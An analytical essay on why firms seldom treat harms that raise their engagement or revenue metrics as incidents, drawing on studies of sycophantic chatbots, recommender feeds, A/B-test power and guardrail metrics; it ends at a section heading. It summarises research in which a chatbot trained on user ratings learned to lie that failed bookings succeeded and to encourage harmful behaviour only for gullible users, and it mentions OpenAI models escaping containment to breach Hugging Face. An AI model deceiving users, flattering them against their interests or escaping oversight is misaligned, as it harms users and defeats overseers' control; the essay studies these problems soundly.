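# Why firms cannot report their core success metric as an incident

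## Proxies, business metrics and incident reports

Companies that run recommendation feeds, chatbots and other AI products judge them by a few numbers, such as daily users, time spent and revenue. When an outage lowers these numbers, engineers see the drop on their dashboards within minutes, and everyone in the company agrees that something has failed. But the same numbers rise if a feed or chatbot keeps distressed people scrolling or talking when they would do better to stop, so the harm looks like success on the dashboard. If the company reports only what it judges to be a failure, this kind of harm may never appear in the incident reports that regulators, researchers and other companies use to learn what went wrong.

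Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in chats with six popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app answered with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something by leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. A manager looking only at time spent would see the increase but not the anger. However, the participants were ordinary adults in controlled chats, not people in distress, and the messages also made them more inclined to quit the app, so the gain may not last.

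### Proxies and KPIs

Time spent is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want, which is usually harder to measure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the everyday example of standardised tests, which students can learn to pass without learning the material. The classic warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the pattern may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. The best-known version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s.

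A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number by which a firm judges its own success. Companies collect thousands of figures, but KPIs are the ones people act on. In *Why Facebook's Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money*, Walk recalls leading YouTube's consumer product team when Google's leadership asked it to raise revenue as well as user numbers. To free up staff, he took people off a project to improve YouTube's comments, which were full of abuse. Everyone wanted better comments, but comments had no link to a "first-tier KPI, like revenue, uploads, or playbacks", so the improvements had to wait.

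Companies also use KPIs to decide which changes to release to the public. They usually run an A/B test, giving a new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes such a test of a change to the recommender at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The engineers measured only what users did, counting sessions in which a user saved, searched for or clicked on something, total time spent, and daily, weekly and monthly active users. They took increases in sessions and time as support for the claim that the quality of engagement had improved. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which studies how much viewing Netflix's recommender generates, makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because the same choices could result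 from different mechanisms with different implications for welfare.

A firm's core metrics can affect its employees' evaluations and pay. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees spoke of "North Star" metrics, the figures that align every team in a company, and the researchers conclude that firms were likely to evaluate staff on their contribution to those figures rather than on ethical goals. One interviewee had been told that it would change everything if a chief executive made ethics or fairness part of a North Star metric. Executives' pay often depends on such figures too, which is why Mondaq's *SEC Release on Key Performance Metrics Has Implications for Compensation Professionals Too* presents a piece of financial regulation as relevant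 to the people who design bonus plans.

That regulation, the *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), concerns what firms tell investors. It was issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. A firm that publishes a KPI should explain how it calculates the number, how managers use it and why they believe investors will find it useful. The SEC's examples, as JD Supra lists them, include sales per square foot and daily and monthly active users. AI companies now publish such figures too. The prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 reported more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. That rate means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend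 roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Firms can change their KPIs, and OpenAI has recently done so. In August 2025 the company wrote, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* it pointed to record numbers of weekly and daily active users. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the new "north star" would be revenue. Specifically, it would be time-discounted revenue, meaning expected future income converted to its value today. Mint's *ChatGPT's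 free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes how his memo applies this: if the same spending would win more weekly users in one region and more expected revenue in another, the company should, all else equal, prefer the revenue. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, Brockman called weekly active users a proxy metric, still one step away from revenue. For someone using ChatGPT, revenue is also a proxy, for whether the product did them any good.

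### What has to happen before a report exists

An incident report records a harm or near miss so that people can find its causes and keep it from happening again. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) adds accountability to these purposes. Safety tests before launch cannot anticipate everything that happens once millions of people use a system, so incident reports have to cover what the tests miss. Before a company makes such a report, someone inside it has to notice the problem, classify it, escalate it and disclose it.

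Companies detect incidents partly through software that looks for anomalies and for figures that cross a threshold, but it misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. Where the effects are diffuse, the company may detect nothing until someone affected complains. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the same difficulty arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because the firms that deploy them monitor them but may not see the consequences further downstream.

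Someone must then classify the signal by separating false alarms from genuine incidents and judging how serious each incident is. This requires a definition of an incident, and the definitions in laws and public databases differ. It also requires a failure criterion, the test an organisation uses to decide that something has gone wrong. The criterion is obvious for an outage, but for a chatbot that people overuse, a company would first have to decide how much use is too much and who should make that judgment.

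Escalation passes the warning to someone with the authority to declare a failure and order a remedy. The analyst who first sees a problem rarely has that authority. Ali and colleagues interviewed someone who had left a company where he expected to be the one to tell teams to stop a product before launch. He said staff in that position were often not senior enough to make the decision. In practice, escalation and classification overlap, since the power to call something an incident may rest with the people at the top of the escalation path.

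The last step in reporting an incident is disclosing it to a regulator, a database or the public, and a firm may be unwilling to do this even when the earlier steps have gone well. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that the drawbacks of sharing an incident, such as bad publicity, fall on the organisation that shares it, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it. That problem affects reports of every kind, including those of plain malfunctions. Harm that raises the metric may drop out of the reporting process long before disclosure.

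### The argument in six premises

The argument for expecting this runs as follows.

1. The AI system optimises a proxy that is also the firm's KPI.
2. Over some range, raising that number harms people.
3. The firm notices failures mainly through shortfalls in its metrics.
4. Warnings from elsewhere reach no one entitled to call growth in the KPI a failure.
5. Calling it a failure would cost the firm the gain itself.
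6. Reporting begins only once the firm has classified the event as an incident.

Therefore the firms that cause such harms seldom report them.

This argument combines claims from machine learning research, studies of how technology companies work, and the literature on incident reporting. No single author makes the whole argument, and people who accept one premise may not accept the others.

The study of metrics covers the first two premises. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) states the link in premise 1 for video platforms, whose recommenders optimise for prolonged viewing to increase advertising revenue. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that overemphasising a metric leads to manipulation, gaming and a fixation on short-term goals, and that current business practices make this worse. Recommender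 research describes the harm in premise 2 more specifically. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises work by Anwar and Hardt that separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests, and shows that a recommender can exploit the gap by steering people towards options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied.

The words "over some range" in premise 2 mean that it requires only a stretch in which a KPI keeps rising while users or others are worse off. Much of the KPI's growth may still be good for people. Suppose that a measured proxy, M, and the thing of value, V, have risen together in past data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V, because choosing policies by M can change the relationship between the two. That policy need not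 be harmful, and the same paper notes that some proxies never turn bad and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes over-optimisation as using a metric that can improve a system to the point where pushing it further achieves nothing or does damage.

Premises 3 to 5 concern what happens inside the firm, and the interviews by Ali and colleagues illustrate each. A director at a large technology company, under the pseudonym Siva, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said that launches went through review, that there were launch metrics, and that ethical issues "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This illustrates premise 3, because the criticism came through a channel the director did not count.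 On premise 4, a former ethics worker complained that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when an ethical concern got in the way of a launch. Walk raises the related concern that a company may equip a responsible AI team to study its products and then forbid it to make any change that hurts business metrics.

The clearest testimony on premise 5 comes from a doctoral student who had interned at a company whose business model centred on engagement. His job was to find evidence of real-life harm from the platform that would persuade the company it would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by throttling it. He could not recall seeing any evidence that concrete while he was there. Nobody has to meet this test to report an outage, because fixing an outage brings back users and money, whereas fixing a harm that raises the KPI means giving up some of the increase.

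Premise 6 connects the blind spots in premises 3 to 5 with reporting. They would matter much less if outsiders could file the report, or if a rule required firms to record certain events regardless of the firms' own opinion of them. The argument also does not apply to most AI incidents. For example, nobody needed to overrule a success metric to call it a failure when OpenAI's models escaped containment and breached the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Mint mentions this event among the reasons for scrutiny of OpenAI's safety practices.

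The strength of the conclusion depends on how one reads "seldom". The strong reading is that firms cannot report these harms. If a firm defines success as growth in the KPI, then "the KPI grew, and this was a failure" is close to a contradiction for the firm, and no employee has the standing to assert it. Good intentions do not remove this obstacle, because it lies in how the firm defines failure and who may declare one. The weak reading is that firms could report these harms but rarely will, because the signals are faint and acting on them is expensive.

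A single well-documented case of a firm publicly acknowledging growth in its main metric as a failure could refute the strong reading. OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable is an obvious candidate. The weak reading allows for such cases as long as they are rare relative to the harm. This makes it more plausible but also harder to test, because someone would have to count the harms that firms did not report. The two readings also have different implications for policy. If firms cannot classify such harm as an incident, a law that requires them to report incidents but lets them decide what counts as one will miss it, however large the fine. If they merely prefer not to, penalties or protection for employees who speak up might change how often they do.

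## When the optimised proxy is the firm's own measure of success

Three quantities are enough to distinguish harmful rises in a metric from harmless ones. M is the metric that the system optimises, such as minutes of use or loans approved. W is the welfare of everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. P is the firm's payoff, the money it makes over an accounting period, such as a quarter or a year. When M rises, P and W can each rise or fall, and four combinations matter.

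| Situation | Metric M | Payoff P this period | Payoff P later | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gain | up | up | up | up |
| Gaming at the firm's expense | up | down | down | usually down |
| Profitable harm | up | up | up or level | down |
| Delayed loss | up | up | down | usually down |

In a shared gain, a recommender finds films that people enjoy, so they watch more and renew their subscriptions. Gaming at the firm's expense happens when the system raises M in a way that costs the firm money. Suppose a travel agency trains a booking chatbot on customers' ratings, and the chatbot earns good ratings by telling people that a failed booking went through. The agency loses the sale and soon hears from customers without tickets, so it wants the fault fixed as much as they do. Goodhart's law began with a similar case, in which the pattern failed the same authorities who had relied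 on it.

The six-premise argument is about profitable harm, in which M and P rise together while users or third parties bear a loss that never reaches the firm. In a delayed loss, the firm does lose money, but only after it has recorded its results, because customers leave or courts award damages. Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, looked successful for years before it paid penalties. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested may also be a case of delayed loss, since the messages that kept people talking also made them more inclined to quit. A firm that judged itself over ten years would count a delayed loss as an ordinary loss, but a manager whose bonus depends on quarterly results sees growth.

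Profitable harm is easy to confuse with faulty measurement. If a bug counts every session twice, the growth disappears once an engineer corrects the count, but if a chatbot keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning, the minutes are real and more accurate measurement would still show the growth. Profitable harm also differs from deliberate exploitation, which requires someone who knows about the harm and chooses it. An optimiser that tries many variants and keeps those that raise M will keep harmful ones too if W plays no part in the selection, even if nobody intends the harm or knows about it. But once managers have seen good evidence of the harm and keep the feature anyway, they are choosing it.

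### An invented lender

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on applications for small loans, and its KPI is the number of loans it approves. Out of 1,000 applicants, the old version approved 600 and the new version approves 700, so the quarterly results show 16.7% growth in approvals. A year later, 30 of the 600 borrowers whom both versions approved have defaulted (5%), as have 20 of the 100 whom only the new version approved (20%).

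Whether anyone at the lender calls this a failure depends on what a default costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default loses it $600. The added loans then bring in 80 × $100 = $8,000 and lose 20 × $600 = $12,000, so profit on all the loans falls from $39,000 to $35,000. The loss is delayed, so the lender will find it and tighten the system if it checks its books after a year, but will see the 16.7% increase if it looks only at the quarter.

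If the lender can seize collateral, so that a default costs it only $300, the added loans still bring in $8,000 but lose $6,000. Every default appears in the lender's books, and the new system still looks like an improvement. Since four of the added borrowers repay for each one who defaults, the added loans are profitable whenever a default costs the lender less than four times what it earns on a repaid loan.

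The same four-to-one threshold applies to the added borrowers. The 80 who repay have presumably gained something from the loan, so the group is worse off only if a default hurts a person more than four times as much as a repaid loan helps one. That is plausible if the collateral was the car they drove to work. The lender's ratio of loss to gain need not match the borrowers'. If the lender's is below four and the borrowers' is above four, the result is profitable harm, in which approvals and profits rise while the borrowers as a group lose.

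Selling the loans makes this outcome more likely. Suppose the lender sells each loan to investors within the quarter for $40 more than it lent. The added loans now earn it $4,000 regardless of what happens to the borrowers. Defaults costing $600 each would have turned the expansion into a loss for the lender, but now the investors bear that cost. Investors who notice may pay less for the next batch, or their contract may require the lender to buy back loans that default early. Either would return some of the loss to the lender, though perhaps not within the period it monitors. If none of the loss returns, the lender sees only the growth.

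Lending is a fairly favourable case because lenders routinely count defaults, whereas nobody records it when a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend.

### Evidence that the metric and the harm can rise together

Premise 1, that the optimised proxy is also the firm's KPI, is best supported for social media platforms funded by advertising. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), a review of the field, their general aim of keeping users entertained is too vague to determine which posts to show each user. Ranking systems therefore predict specific user actions. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

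The link between the proxy and the firm's success is looser for chatbots. Firms have reasons to train on users' ratings, since the ratings cost nothing and satisfied users come back. But a thumbs-up doesn't itself bring in revenue, and a flat-fee subscriber who chats for longer uses more computing power without paying more. Premise 1 therefore fits an ad-funded feed better than a subscription-funded chatbot.

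Premise 2, that raising the number harms people over some range, needs evidence on M and W from the same people. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those where the forum had found the poster at fault. On average, 11 leading language models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

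The researchers then asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it over eight turns with a chatbot. Each participant got either a flattering model, which endorsed what they had done, or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of returning to the model 13% higher.

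Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read scenarios, produced larger shifts in judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read flattery. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had covered the live chats and one of these scenario experiments, with 1,604 people in all. In the experiment added for the journal, readers trusted advice labelled as human more than advice labelled as AI, but the flattery swayed both groups about equally.

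A firm that ran an A/B test on these two chatbots and looked only at ratings and return visits would probably launch the flattering one. That inference assumes people who say they will come back do so, which the experiments did not check. The experiments also measured willingness to apologise after one session, not what happened to the friendship. The participants' own conflicts only resembled cases in which Reddit users had blamed the poster, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The comparison had no neutral chatbot, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

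If users reward flattery, training on their ratings should produce more of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds. The simulated users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, a risky decision or political questions. Within a few rounds, ratings and harmful behaviour rose together. For example, the chatbot encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

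In another version, only 2% of the users who came with personal problems were gullible enough to reward harmful answers. The trained chatbot gave harmful answers to those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between it and the original model. This matters for premise 2 because an average over all users can look good while W falls sharply for a few. Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk customers out of travelling.

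The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward harm, so it shows what training on ratings can do if some users behave this way, but not how many real users do. Evidence from real products came later. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable ChatGPT update, and the 51% figure from Cheng and colleagues comes from models already in public use. Neither proves that user ratings were the cause, since models can also learn flattery from other parts of their training.

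In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

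Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. These political tweets were also much angrier, and the algorithm's selection left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents. Milli and colleagues note that the same algorithm had increased time spent on the site in Twitter's own A/B tests. The feed therefore seems to have brought a small overall gain for both the firm and its users, although engagement and users' wishes diverged on political content.

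How much harm this involved is uncertain. The ratings came from one moment, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people can want to see a tweet without being better off for having seen it. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility. Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference reduced hostility mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A firm that optimised for what users say they want instead of engagement would still be optimising a flawed proxy.

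Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed chatbot users for longer. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

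The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined automated analysis of more than three million conversations with a survey that drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from very heavy users of the voice mode. People who choose to answer a pop-up survey may not be typical. The heavy users' answers differed only slightly from those of other users, but their conversations contained more emotional cues, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. In both studies, very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence.

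Neither study shows that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Phang said that these were correlations from a preliminary study that would need replication.

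The randomised part of the trial appears to count against premise 2. The engaging voice raised the metric, with people using the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for those with text. At the same length of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, although the advantage faded among those who talked for longer. But Fang and colleagues compared people at equal lengths of use, which leaves out any harm the voice did by making people talk for longer, and premise 2 concerns that kind of harm.

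The studies show why total time is a risky KPI if the heaviest users are the ones who suffer. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent 27.7. That one person adds about as much to total time as five average participants, but would barely affect the result of a welfare survey that weighted everyone equally.

The four bodies of research support premise 2 only for flattering advice, political tweets and, less securely, very heavy use. Their evidence on what the firm gains is weaker. Twitter's tests recorded time on the site and the experiments on flattery recorded intentions to return, but none of the researchers could say how much money the behaviour made or lost. It is therefore unclear whether the harm in these cases is profitable or will eventually lose the firms money.

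### When engagement does measure value

A defender of engagement metrics can reply that people mostly go back to things that help them. The best evidence for this comes from health apps. *Implementation of a Mobile Digital Tool Supporting Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) reports a trial of an app for people taking medication for opioid addiction. Among 1,366 patients still in treatment after a week, those who had used the app more than once or twice had about 2.8 to 6.4 times the odds of remaining in treatment at 30 days, compared with those who had hardly used it. *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages* (2021), a study of a system that sends motivational messages to smokers, found that highly engaged users were more likely to quit.

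Both results compare different people, and a motivated patient may both use the app more and stick with treatment. The smoking study concludes that improving engagement is the key to making the system more effective, but showing this would require an experiment. Firms face the same problem when they choose between two versions of a product. Even if more engaged users are better off on average, a change that raises engagement is an improvement only if it also makes the same users better off.

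The kind of engagement matters as well. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with those values, with a correlation of −0.15, though much more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

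People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on participants' own actions are thin, with 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test experimentally whether replies cause the mismatch. Still, the findings suggest that a metric built from deliberate endorsements would track users' values better than one that counts any reaction.

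Even a deliberate rating reflects only what the user knows when giving it. The simulated customers rated the booking chatbot before they could find out that they had no ticket. A rating also leaves out harm to other people. In the experiments on flattery, the person who never got an apology was not asked to rate the chatbot.

Engagement is therefore most trustworthy where users can soon see the result, bear most of any harm themselves and would still approve of their use on reflection. A treatment app can come close to meeting these conditions, and its clinic can also check the engagement figures against whether patients stay in treatment. A firm that runs a feed or general-purpose chatbot has no such outcome to check against unless it asks people how they are doing.

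## Why a rising metric sets off no alarm

Premise 3 is that firms notice failures mainly through shortfalls in their metrics. Engineers who write monitoring software must choose in advance which number will trigger an alert, and whether a rise or a fall will trigger it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Airbnb also has software that can shut down an experiment when it detects damage to a metric.

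Engineers have less reason to write an alert for an unusual rise in a metric such as weekly returning users than for a drop. A sudden jump may make them suspect a counting error or fake accounts, but once they rule these out, they take it as good news.

Monitors also miss many plain malfunctions. Chen and colleagues analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people had raised 38.3% of them, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people raised only 13.7%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service. Monitors had particular trouble detecting invalid outputs, which are poor or inappropriate answers that the model returns without any technical error. Users often reported these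 instead. Invalid outputs made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied in depth, and the rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services.

This only partly supports premise 3. More than a third of the AI incidents reached Microsoft through people, so a firm can learn of trouble without a monitor. But those people had noticed that something was wrong. A customer whose request fails has good reason to complain, whereas participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues gave the flattering chatbot better ratings. Microsoft's database also contains only events that someone logged as incidents, so it cannot show how often harmful successes went unlogged.

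### Aspiration levels

Organisation theorists have an explanation for why good numbers attract little scrutiny. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as solving problems as they arise rather than constantly looking for the best option. Managers have an aspiration level for each goal, which is the lowest result they consider satisfactory. When results fall below that level, managers search for causes and remedies until they find a change they expect to bring results back up. When results are above it, they see no problem and have no reason to search. Greve (2003) took up this account, now known as performance feedback theory, in a book on how firms respond to feedback about their performance.

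A firm bases its aspiration levels mostly on its own past results and those of its rivals. Suppose that 50% of a chatbot's users came back each day last quarter and that a rival manages 48%. A new version that brings back 51% is above both levels, so managers have nothing to explain. They would be just as satisfied if the extra users came back because they had become dependent on the chatbot.

The evidence for the theory is mixed, since many studies find that firms look for changes after poor results but other studies do not. One explanation is that managers who want to think well of themselves focus on whichever goal is going well. This would be worse for users of a product that is growing but doing harm, because managers could focus on growth even if they also had a disappointing measure of users' welfare.

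Firms can set an aspiration level for safety too, as airlines do. In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines changed their fleets in response to their safety and profits. Replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record is expensive, so the two goals conflict, at least in the short run. Gaba and Greve found that airlines did pursue safety, but that less profitable ones responded more strongly. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, after an accident that destroyed a plane, airlines with good safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55% if their profits were low and by 29% if their profits were high. Gaba and Greve attribute the difference to managers' worry about the firm's survival when profits are poor, because managers associate safety with survival.

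The more profitable airlines were generally ahead on safety already, so they may have had less to fix, and selling planes is only one possible response to an accident. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that success makes firms careless. According to BYU, an American university, a study by its professor Peter Madsen found that airlines' accident risk was highest when they were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved away in either direction. Still, the airlines show that a second goal can prompt a search for problems while profits are healthy. Such a goal is easier for airlines to set because crashes are easy to count and can't be mistaken for growth, whereas a chatbot company would first have to decide what to count.

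### Launch rules and guardrail metrics

Firms that run many A/B tests know that a change can improve one number and damage another, so they add guardrail metrics, which must not worsen if a change is to launch. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, under which the firm launches a change only if at least one success metric has improved by more than chance would explain and every guardrail has passed.

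*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrail metrics. In its example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. The guardrail is minutes of podcasts, because listeners might just be switching from one to the other. The team also checks that neither kind of listening has fallen and that the share of users whose app crashed has not risen. Spotify requires some guardrails in every experiment, including app stability and core engagement.

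These guardrails protect one form of engagement from another. A change that led people to play more music and more podcasts when they had meant to go to sleep would pass. Similarly, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb introduced guardrails to stop one team from launching a change that helps its own metrics at the expense of other teams'. An experiment triggers a review if, for example, it lowers a metric by more than a set percentage. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about five of them.

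When a change fails a guardrail, companies often discuss it instead of blocking it. In *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that test changes to an industrial recommender system, such a change goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it "provided the gain is large enough to justify the externality". This makes sense when the guardrail is another business metric, since a company can reasonably accept slightly fewer podcast minutes in return for much more music listening. If the guardrail measured injuries to users, the company would benefit at its users' expense, so a large gain would not justify the harm in the same way.

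A company could still choose a guardrail that measures welfare. It could survey a sample of users about how they feel, or count conversations that show severe distress. Surveys can detect a general decline in mood, but severe distress is so rare that an increase is hard to detect in an A/B test.

### What an A/B test can detect

Before an A/B test, the team decides how many users it needs. This depends on how often it is willing to be wrong. At a significance level of 5%, a change that makes no difference will appear to make one in 5% of tests. At a power of 80%, the test will detect a real change of the expected size in 80% of cases. If p₁ is the rate of some event under the old version and p₂ the rate under the new one, the number of users needed in each arm of the test is approximately

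n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, allowing for changes in either direction, and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Suppose a new version raises the share of users who return daily from 50% to 51%. The expression in square brackets is about 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Dividing gives about 5,000, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 39,000 users per arm. Suppose the same version also raises the share of users who suffer some severe harm from 0.07% to 0.08%. The expression in brackets falls to about 0.0015, but the squared difference falls much further, to 0.00000001, so the team needs about 1.2 million users per arm.

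The rise is hypothetical, but the starting rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. OpenAI also notes that even an accurate detector of a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, the team needs about 3.2 million users per arm.

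| What the test has to detect | Old version | New version | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users returning daily | 50% | 51% | about 39,000 |
| More users severely harmed | 0.07% | 0.08% | about 1.2 million |
| The same harm, measured with an imperfect detector | 0.163% flagged | 0.172% flagged | about 3.2 million |

If the team recruits only the 39,000 users per arm that it needs to measure daily return, and can identify every case of harm, it should expect about 27 cases under the old version and 31 under the new one. Chance could easily produce this difference, so the test would detect the rise only about 7% of the time. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a rise of 0.01 percentage points would affect 50,000 of them. Ten launches like this one would raise the rate from 0.07% to 0.17%, and each test would be unlikely to reveal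 a problem.

Whether a guardrail on this harm would block the launch depends on the test the team chooses. If the team stops a launch only when the data show that harm has increased, the new version will pass about 93% of the time. Spotify's guardrails use a stricter test, which a change passes only if the data rule out a deterioration larger than some margin. With 39,000 users per arm and a margin of 0.01 points, that test would block almost every change, including harmless ones. To let harmless changes through 80% of the time, the team would have to widen the margin so far that the test ruled out only harm rates above roughly 0.12%. A version with a true harm rate of 0.08% would then still pass about 60% of the time.

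However, these figures depend on the harm being rare and only slightly more common under the new version. If the new version doubled the harm from 0.07% to 0.14%, about 34,000 users per arm would be enough. A very large company could also run the larger test, since the 2.4 million people needed to detect the smaller rise would have been just under 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. But if that rise were real, the company should expect the new version to harm about 120 more of the 1.2 million people who received it than the old version would, which is a reason to look for a better method.

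One such method is to test the model before launch on conversations likely to bring out the bad behaviour. OpenAI says it does not rely on real-world measurements alone, partly because mental health emergencies are rare. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders found that 92% of an updated model's responses complied with its policies, compared with 27% for the previous version. A firm can detect a difference that large without a million users. Such tests let a firm compare two versions on a harm it has already thought of, but they do not show how many people a model will harm. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch checks included no such test for sycophancy.

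### How OpenAI launched and withdrew a flattering model

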